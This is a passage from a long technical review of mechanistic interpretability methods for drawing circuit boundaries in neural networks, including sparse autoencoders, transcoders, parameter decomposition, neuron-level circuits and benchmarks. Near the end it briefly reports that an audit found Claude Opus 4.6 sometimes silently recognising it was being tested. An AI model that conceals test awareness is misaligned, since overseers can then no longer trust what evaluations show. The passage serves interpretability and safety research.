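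Researchers can still test a circuit for minimality once they have chosen their units, but they can't use minimality to choose the units. In the ten-neuron layer, the smallest circuit for "A and B" consists of ABC and ABD, as it should. In the two-neuron example, if a later layer counts a feature as present when its reading is above ½, features 2 and 3 have the same smallest circuit, $b$ alone. That circuit omits $a$, although $a$ supplies a quarter of each feature's normal reading. If researchers count directions instead of neurons, each feature has its own one-member circuit.

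Neurons that contribute to several operations fail the specificity criterion, while directions meet it to varying degrees. If a neuron contributes to three operations, ablating it to disable one always disables the other two. Erasing a direction, even the correct one, also damages features that aren't orthogonal to it, though in a large space the damage may be too small to notice.

A double dissociation also doesn't prove that two pathways are fully separate. In the two-neuron table, ablating $a$ harms feature 1 much more than feature 2, and ablating $b$ does the reverse, even though $a$ helps carry both features. Bechtel cites a 1996 study by David Plaut and colleagues in which a single connectionist network produced a double dissociation.

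A double dissociation may still indicate some localisation. LibreTexts describes how Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and removed each of its 16 hidden units in turn. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it. They concluded that a network can't show a double dissociation without some localisation of function. The two-neuron example fits this conclusion, because feature 1 lies entirely on $a$. Features 2 and 3, which depend on both neurons to the same extent, don't dissociate.

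### Spread over many parts or sharing the same ones

A mechanism can be spread over many parts and still have a clear boundary. If 100 neurons carry a feature and do nothing else, the boundary goes around all 100. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* considers brain regions that have no well-defined function alone but perform one together. Researchers could then localise the function to the group, but not to a single region.

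Two mechanisms can also share some parts and still have clear boundaries, as breathing and swallowing share the throat. The circuits for "A and B" and "A and C" both contain ABC, but each also contains a neuron the other lacks. The boundary is in doubt when two mechanisms share all their parts, as features 2 and 3 do, because a list of neurons then can't separate one from the other.

Some philosophers would say such a system has no mechanisms. Burnston (2019), in *Getting over Atomism*, quotes Daniel Weiskopf's view that giving several functions to one part violates the specialisation that mechanisms require. Burnston replies that this rules out only "atomism", which assigns each part a function with little reference to the rest of the system. In Burnston's alternative, contextualism, a part's function can change with context, and researchers can decompose the system separately in each context.

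Contextualism works for features 2 and 3 when they occur at different times, because a positive value of $b$ then indicates feature 2 and a negative value indicates feature 3. Contextualism doesn't work when both are present at equal strength, because their effects on $b$ cancel and the neuron is silent. In that context, $b$ has no single function that would explain its activity, so a researcher has to treat its value as the sum of the two features' contributions.

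Under Craver's definition of constitutive relevance, a mechanism includes a part's activity as well as the part, so two mechanisms could share the same neurons but differ in the activities they contribute to them. But a realist still has to explain why the activity in this plane consists of three features rather than two, since two perpendicular directions are enough to describe every point in it.

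Ordinary inputs could provide a reason to single out these three directions. If the features seldom occur together, most activity will lie on three rays from the origin, one for each feature. Sparse autoencoders search for such patterns. It would be further evidence if different earlier components wrote along the three directions, or if later components read them separately, because these are facts about the weights and not just about the chosen inputs.

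## Methods that choose new units of decomposition

Two neurons define a plane containing infinitely many directions, so anyone who uses directions to set a mechanism's boundary needs a rule for choosing them. Some researchers learn the directions from a network's activations, and others split its weights into new components. In 2026, several groups argued that ordinary neurons were already good enough units.

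| Proposal | What counts as a part | What selects the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction in the activations at one place in the network | Rebuilding the activations with few directions active at once |
| Transcoder | A unit that imitates part of an MLP's computation | Rebuilding the MLP's output from its input with few units active at once |
| Parameter decomposition | A component of the weights | Components that add up to the weights, are simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input |
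| Neurons | One hidden unit of an MLP | The network's own design, which applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately |

### Directions learned from activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few of them at a time. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

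Here $f$ lists the strength of every feature, $g$ sets negative values to 0, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. The researcher chooses the number of features and $\lambda$, which determines how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

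In the example of three features stored in two neurons, this rule finds the right directions. Suppose the features occur one at a time, at strength 1. An SAE with one unit per feature rebuilds every activation exactly, with strengths that add up to 1. An SAE with four units, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each neuron, also rebuilds every activation exactly, but it needs two units to represent feature 2 or 3, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the three feature directions.

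Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, using gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output and keeping the features with the largest effects. Because an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, they also treated the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, as a possible node. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness partly because it includes an error node that nobody can interpret.

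These errors can make a model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a state-of-the-art SAE's reconstruction replaces a language model's residual stream at one layer, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A circuit that spans several layers needs several SAEs, and their errors can compound.

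### Why larger dictionaries give different features

Sparsity can also favour the wrong units. A network might represent red, blue, circle and square along four perpendicular directions, and later use colour and shape separately. An SAE with a unit for each of these properties needs two units for a red square, each at strength 1, so the strengths add up to 2. Another SAE could instead have four units, one for each combination, such as "red square". It would also make no errors, but it would need only one unit at a time, at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). Training for sparsity would therefore favour the combinations, even though the network computes with the separate properties.

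Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some made the smaller SAE more accurate, which showed that it had been missing information. Others could only replace features that the smaller SAE already had. They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which split many of them into more general features. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

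A small dictionary misses some features, while a large one contains features that are really combinations of other features. Sharkey lists this among the unsolved problems with SAEs, along with feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, one broad feature becomes several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. In absorption, a feature for words that begin with S might fail to activate on "snake" because the feature for "snake" already includes that information. Anyone who ablated the S feature would then underestimate how widely the network uses first letters. Sharkey concludes that sparsity may be the wrong thing to optimise.

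Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other methods or choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Choosing the size by task is a form of pluralism, and it makes the size of a circuit depend on the size of the dictionary. If the network uses one broad feature, a small dictionary may give a circuit with one node and a larger dictionary a circuit with ten, even though the network hasn't changed.

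### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE describes the activations at one place, but not how an MLP turns the features it receives into the features it writes. A transcoder imitates that step, taking the MLP's input and predicting its output through a sparse list of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version at the AI company Anthropic. A feature in layer $\ell'$ reads from the residual stream there and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

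$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of everything that feature $i$ writes, joined into one long vector.

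The transcoders trained for an 18-layer model had up to ten million features. When the largest one replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the replacement model's error back at every layer and position, and froze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the added errors guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether other features responded as the graph predicted. The results were generally consistent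 with the graphs, with some deviations.

One prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to features that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

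Two omissions affect where such a circuit appears to end. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past one. With frozen attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. For IOI, the graph would leave out the main job of the S-inhibition heads, which is to steer the name movers' attention.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The trained transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table. They activated on whole input combinations and wrote the intermediate and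 final results at once, so the transcoder's circuit has one step instead of the network's two.

The reason is that the penalty is lower for one feature that writes to two layers than for two features that write to one layer each. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, so if $\tanh$ is nearly linear, its penalty is about 1.41. Two separate features have a total penalty of 2. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. This is only indirect evidence of skipped steps, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small.

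Even with perfect features, researchers would still have to decide which connections belong to a mechanism. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features whose directions overlap have a nonzero virtual weight between them even if they never appear in the same text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A boundary drawn from weights alone would include such connections, so researchers also need to know which ones the model uses.

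### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components. According to Sharkey, who helped develop the method, the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The aim is the shortest description of how the network works across its training data.

Dan Braun and colleagues turned these requirements into three losses in 2025. If $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $P_c$ for component $c$, the losses are

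$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2, \qquad D\Big(M(x;\theta),\, M\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c \in K(x)} P_c\big)\Big), \qquad \sum_{c \in K(x)} \sum_{l,m} |\sigma_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term is zero when the components add up to the weights. In the second term, $K(x)$ is the small set of components with the largest estimated effects on input $x$, and $D$ measures how much the output changes when the network runs with only those components. The third term uses the singular values $\sigma$ of each component's matrix in each layer $l$. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction. The third term favours such matrices because, with $p$ below 1, the penalty is larger for many small singular values than for one large one.

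The weights that store three features in two neurons show how this works:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

Splitting $W$ by rows gives one component per neuron, and splitting it by columns gives one per feature. Both sets add up to $W$, and all the components are equally simple in the sense that each has one nonzero singular value. But when only feature 2 is present, the network needs both rows and just one column. If the three features occur alone equally often, the network needs an average of 1.67 rows or exactly one column, so the second loss is lower for the columns.

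The preference depends on the data. If features 2 and 3 always occurred together at equal strength, their effects on the second neuron would cancel, so the network would never need the second row. It would then need only one row for any given input, but two columns whenever that pair appeared.

Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. One stored five features in two dimensions. Another approximated 100 simple functions with 50 hidden neurons, and in a third the mechanisms were spread over two layers. Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced the estimated effects with a more reliable method later that year. They split each weight matrix into components that read and write one direction each, and train a function to predict how much each component matters on an input, $g_c(x)$, from 0 to 1. They then multiply every component by

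$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with $g_c = 1$ always stays intact, while one with $g_c = 0$ may shrink by any amount. The output has to stay the same under these random changes, and a penalty keeps the $g_c$ values low. This method worked on somewhat larger toy models and identified their mechanisms better.

Removing many supposedly unnecessary components together is a strict test of what lies outside a mechanism, because the network has to work without all of them. If heads A and B can each do the job, they can't both count as unnecessary. But the penalty still favours keeping only one, even when the intact network uses both, so the method, like earlier ones, can miss redundant components.

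Sharkey concludes from parameter decomposition that mechanisms, not features, are the basic units of neural networks. On this view, a feature is just a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This would explain why some features seem to need several dimensions and why some representations span several layers, since a component of the weights can have several dimensions and span several layers. If the components add up to the whole network, the method also can't leave out any mechanism, and the same requirement limits how finely it can split them.

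Adam Shai objected in a comment that one could make the same argument for "activation decomposition" by defining mechanisms as circuits of activation features. Sharkey accepted that the method keeps most of the earlier ideas and said it wasn't yet a new paradigm. Requiring the components to add up to the network's weights is a real difference, since an SAE can have any number of features. But Sharkey notes that infinitely many sets of components meet this requirement. Researchers therefore choose among them by minimality and simplicity, and still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

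These components are also mechanisms in a different sense from the philosophers', because researchers can find them without first naming a phenomenon. This makes them closer to a list of parts that might be assembled into a mechanism for IOI. When Sharkey wrote in June 2025, the methods were not robust or scalable enough to show that they would solve the problems of SAEs in practice.

### Circuits made of neurons

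Researchers had turned to SAEs partly because circuits made of neurons seemed too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to measure an MLP's output, where the last weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead measured the neurons' own activations, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

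They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the difference between the logits of verbs such as "is" and "are". Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, the neuron circuits became about as small as the SAE circuits. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating it removed almost all of the model's preference for one verb form over the other.

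The connections were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The circuits contained only MLP neurons, so they don't show which attention heads belong to the mechanism.

Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons for this question, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups Anthropic found in another model with cross-layer transcoders. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states.

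Such agreement between different units and different models supports the realist view, but less strongly than it appears to, because a person selected the 23 neurons and scaling them by a factor of −4 can push them far outside their normal range. More generally, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

### Neurons with one main job

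In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

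The essay also reinterprets the classic evidence for superposition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that, according to Cammarata, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. In a network with a modernised architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

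Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function broadens during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This account explains how the mixture arose, but a shared origin doesn't make two uses a single function, so a researcher drawing a boundary today could reasonably count them separately.

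*Media Monitor* reports two critical responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some were truly polysemantic. Using short descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, a judge model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

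Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two prompts that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

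Facts were still distributed, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

### How much of the case for superposition remains

The new evidence weakens the claim that MLP neurons are arbitrary mixtures. It also weakens the practical argument for SAEs, since neurons can give equally small circuits without the unexplained error that SAEs leave. If neurons mostly serve one operation each, the ten-neuron layer in which every neuron served three may not be representative of trained MLPs.

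Superposition remains, however. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron represents something different, the stream must carry far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be orthogonal. Neurons that are individually clean can still interfere when they communicate, which is the problem with connections that Turner and colleagues describe.

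The number of neurons needed can be a problem even when the share is small. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also found that Tigges and colleagues' figure left out an expert that is always active. With it included, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule.

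These numbers are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement, because Arora and colleagues had to preserve only the difference between two verbs, while inneratom-ai had to preserve the model's predictions in general. A narrow phenomenon can have a small mechanism even if the network's full computation is very large. But as the phenomenon becomes broader, the list of parts soon becomes too long to serve as an explanation, even if each part is clear.

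### Moving away from complete accounts

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

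Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Models have behaved in unwanted ways that need investigating, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. A complete account of the mechanisms has also proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems the team could solve more directly.

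Neither decision implies that networks lack real mechanisms, since a team may give up on a complete map because it takes too many resources. But some of the newer tools do not need a list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so. An auditor can use that information without knowing which heads or neurons recognised the test or where that mechanism ends.

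## Networks whose mechanisms are known or made sparse by design

Nobody knows where the IOI mechanism in GPT-2 small ends, so researchers can't check whether a proposed boundary is correct. They can avoid this problem by testing their methods on systems they already understand, or by training networks whose mechanisms are small enough to check by hand.

### Neuroscience applied to a computer chip

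An early warning came from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction, decodes it, moves numbers between small stores called registers, and adds them in an arithmetic unit. The study treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", although the simulation only got as far as starting them up.

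| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Deleting one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | These transistors do general jobs, such as adding |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
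| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator (where results collect) | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | How the chip processes information |

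Deletion is the only intervention in the table, and the method closest to ablating attention heads. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when deleted, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped some games but not others. It would be careless to call one of the last group a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from deletion if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, since each game uses many operations at once.

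The chip Jonas and Kording studied has well-defined parts, so failing to find a boundary with their methods is poor evidence that a system has none. But they didn't use the strongest tests now applied to neural networks. They deleted transistors only one at a time, and they didn't run a proposed part on its own or replace its signals with those recorded from another run.

### Networks compiled from a program

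Neural networks with known mechanisms provide a closer test. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program written in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. A RASP operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

The main example that Lindner and colleagues give is the program that Miller and colleagues later used to compare types of ablation. It computes what share of the characters so far are "x", in two steps. For the input "xacx", the compiled network computes:

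| Step | Component | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this character "x"? | First MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of those answers so far | Second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input and two hold the results of the two steps. The mechanism has an exact boundary because the compiler gives each variable its own directions in the stream, at right angles to those of all the others, and no other variable uses them anywhere in the network.

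Both compiled circuits in Shi and colleagues' study passed a strict test, which shows that passing one is possible. But compiled networks are unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues had made some compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which pushed the less important features into superposition, but components that had been entirely zero stayed zero.

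### Networks trained to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train an ordinary transformer to use a circuit chosen in advance. They start from the training method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, in which the researcher assigns each variable of an algorithm to a component of the network. The researcher then replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, and trains the network until its output matches the algorithm's output when the corresponding variable is swapped in the same way.

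The training leaves a gap because it never intervenes on components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ in one component, but two others output $x$ and $-x$. On an input of 1, the three outputs are 5, 1 and −1, which add up to the correct 5. Replacing the first component's output with its value for another input also gives the right result, since the other two still cancel. But if a researcher replaces only the second component's output with its value for an input of 4, the total becomes 8, so that component affects the answer even though it is supposed to lie outside the mechanism.

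Gupta and colleagues close the gap with an extra penalty:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a component outside the circuit, $N^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on input $b$ when $V$ takes its value from input $s$, and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. The penalty is low only if swapping the value of $V$ does not change the answer.

Gupta and colleagues made 86 networks this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Each layer has up to four heads, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. In the 16 networks they evaluated most closely, every swap on the validation data gave the intended result. In the example they show, the weights resemble those of an ordinarily trained network much more than compiled weights do.

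Even these boundaries depend on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only components inside the circuit had an effect, but with zero ablation, some components outside it did too. The penalty allows an outside component to supply a constant value, which mean ablation preserves and zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. Researchers must therefore still decide whether constant background conditions belong to a mechanism, even when they built it themselves.

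### How well the searches do

When the true circuit is known, researchers can score a circuit search by how highly it ranks the circuit's edges. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC, which deletes edges one by one, did best overall, and EAP-IG, the refined gradient method, was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns a mask over nodes, although neither was clearly better in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand. Some of these differences may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until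 every swap worked, and small gradients put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set common tasks and scores for such comparisons in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) and opened public leaderboards for new methods. They also trained a network with a known IOI circuit. The table shows how well each method recovers that circuit, alongside the method's CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the true circuit is unknown. A lower CMD means that the method's circuits stay closer to the model's behaviour. The results are the baselines published with the benchmark.

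| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | CMD in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, applied to inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best score in GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many. Neither reason obviously explains a score so far below guessing. EAP with mean ablation finds the known edges well but does much worse on CMD. Methods that use resampling ablation have some advantage on CMD because the evaluation also used it.

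The two columns come from different networks, so the mismatch may reflect differences between the networks as well as between the scores. The table also includes only one known circuit, and random rankings scored 0.44 on it, so small differences in AUROC mean little. Still, the method with the most faithful circuits may not be the one that finds the true edges. Across all the benchmark's tasks and models, the version of EAP-IG applied to inputs had the best average faithfulness scores.

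The benchmark's other half tests methods for locating a single variable in a model's activations. DAS, which learns directions that fit a proposed algorithm, generally did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. For example, one proposed variable in Gemma-2 2B holds the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice science question. Averaged over layers, swapping its value gave the predicted output 76% of the time with DAS, 63% with a selection of ordinary dimensions and 54% with sparse autoencoder features.

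No method did well on another variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Even at the best layer in Gemma-2, swaps gave the predicted output only 46% of the time. Because the model's algorithm isn't known, the score doesn't show whether the methods failed to find the variable or the model adds without carrying a 1.

### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

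They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is one neuron, one channel inside a head, or one point where a component reads or writes a single dimension of the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches to keep task errors and the number of nodes low. They held each deleted node at its average value over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Before scoring a circuit, they also rescaled and shifted its output logits, and they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

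At any given task loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted text equally well. Each circuit was sufficient by construction, since the search stopped only when the circuit could do the task with everything else ablated. When Gao and colleagues tested necessity by ablating only the circuit, performance collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. So the mechanism is small, but it is not a nearly separate module.

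Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one, and the full model did make this mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because it concerns inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

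Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Making a model sparser at a fixed size reduces its ability. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

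Removing weights after training doesn't have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image model made its weights more modular but its circuits slightly larger. Circuits contained 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units in the dense model and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can also misrepresent how a sparse network computes. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the circuit search. Circuits were again smaller than in a dense model on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is". About 30 nodes were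 enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

In one pronoun circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the intact model the same head attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive for male names in the intact model but negative for female names in the circuit.

Drori searched for circuits that perform a simplified indirect object identification (IOI) task, predicting the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model could choose the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Both rules work when the two people differ in gender, and the searches used only such sentences. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that used the second rule and therefore failed almost completely when both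 people had the same gender. The intact model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The experiments used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, but Drori suspects mean ablation would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces an excluded node's value with any value it takes on real text. One reply to Drori's post proposes letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on deleting nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

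### Few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit how many neurons can be active, not how many weights can be nonzero. They trained their main model, which has five layers, on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to its output. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicts the stories about as well.

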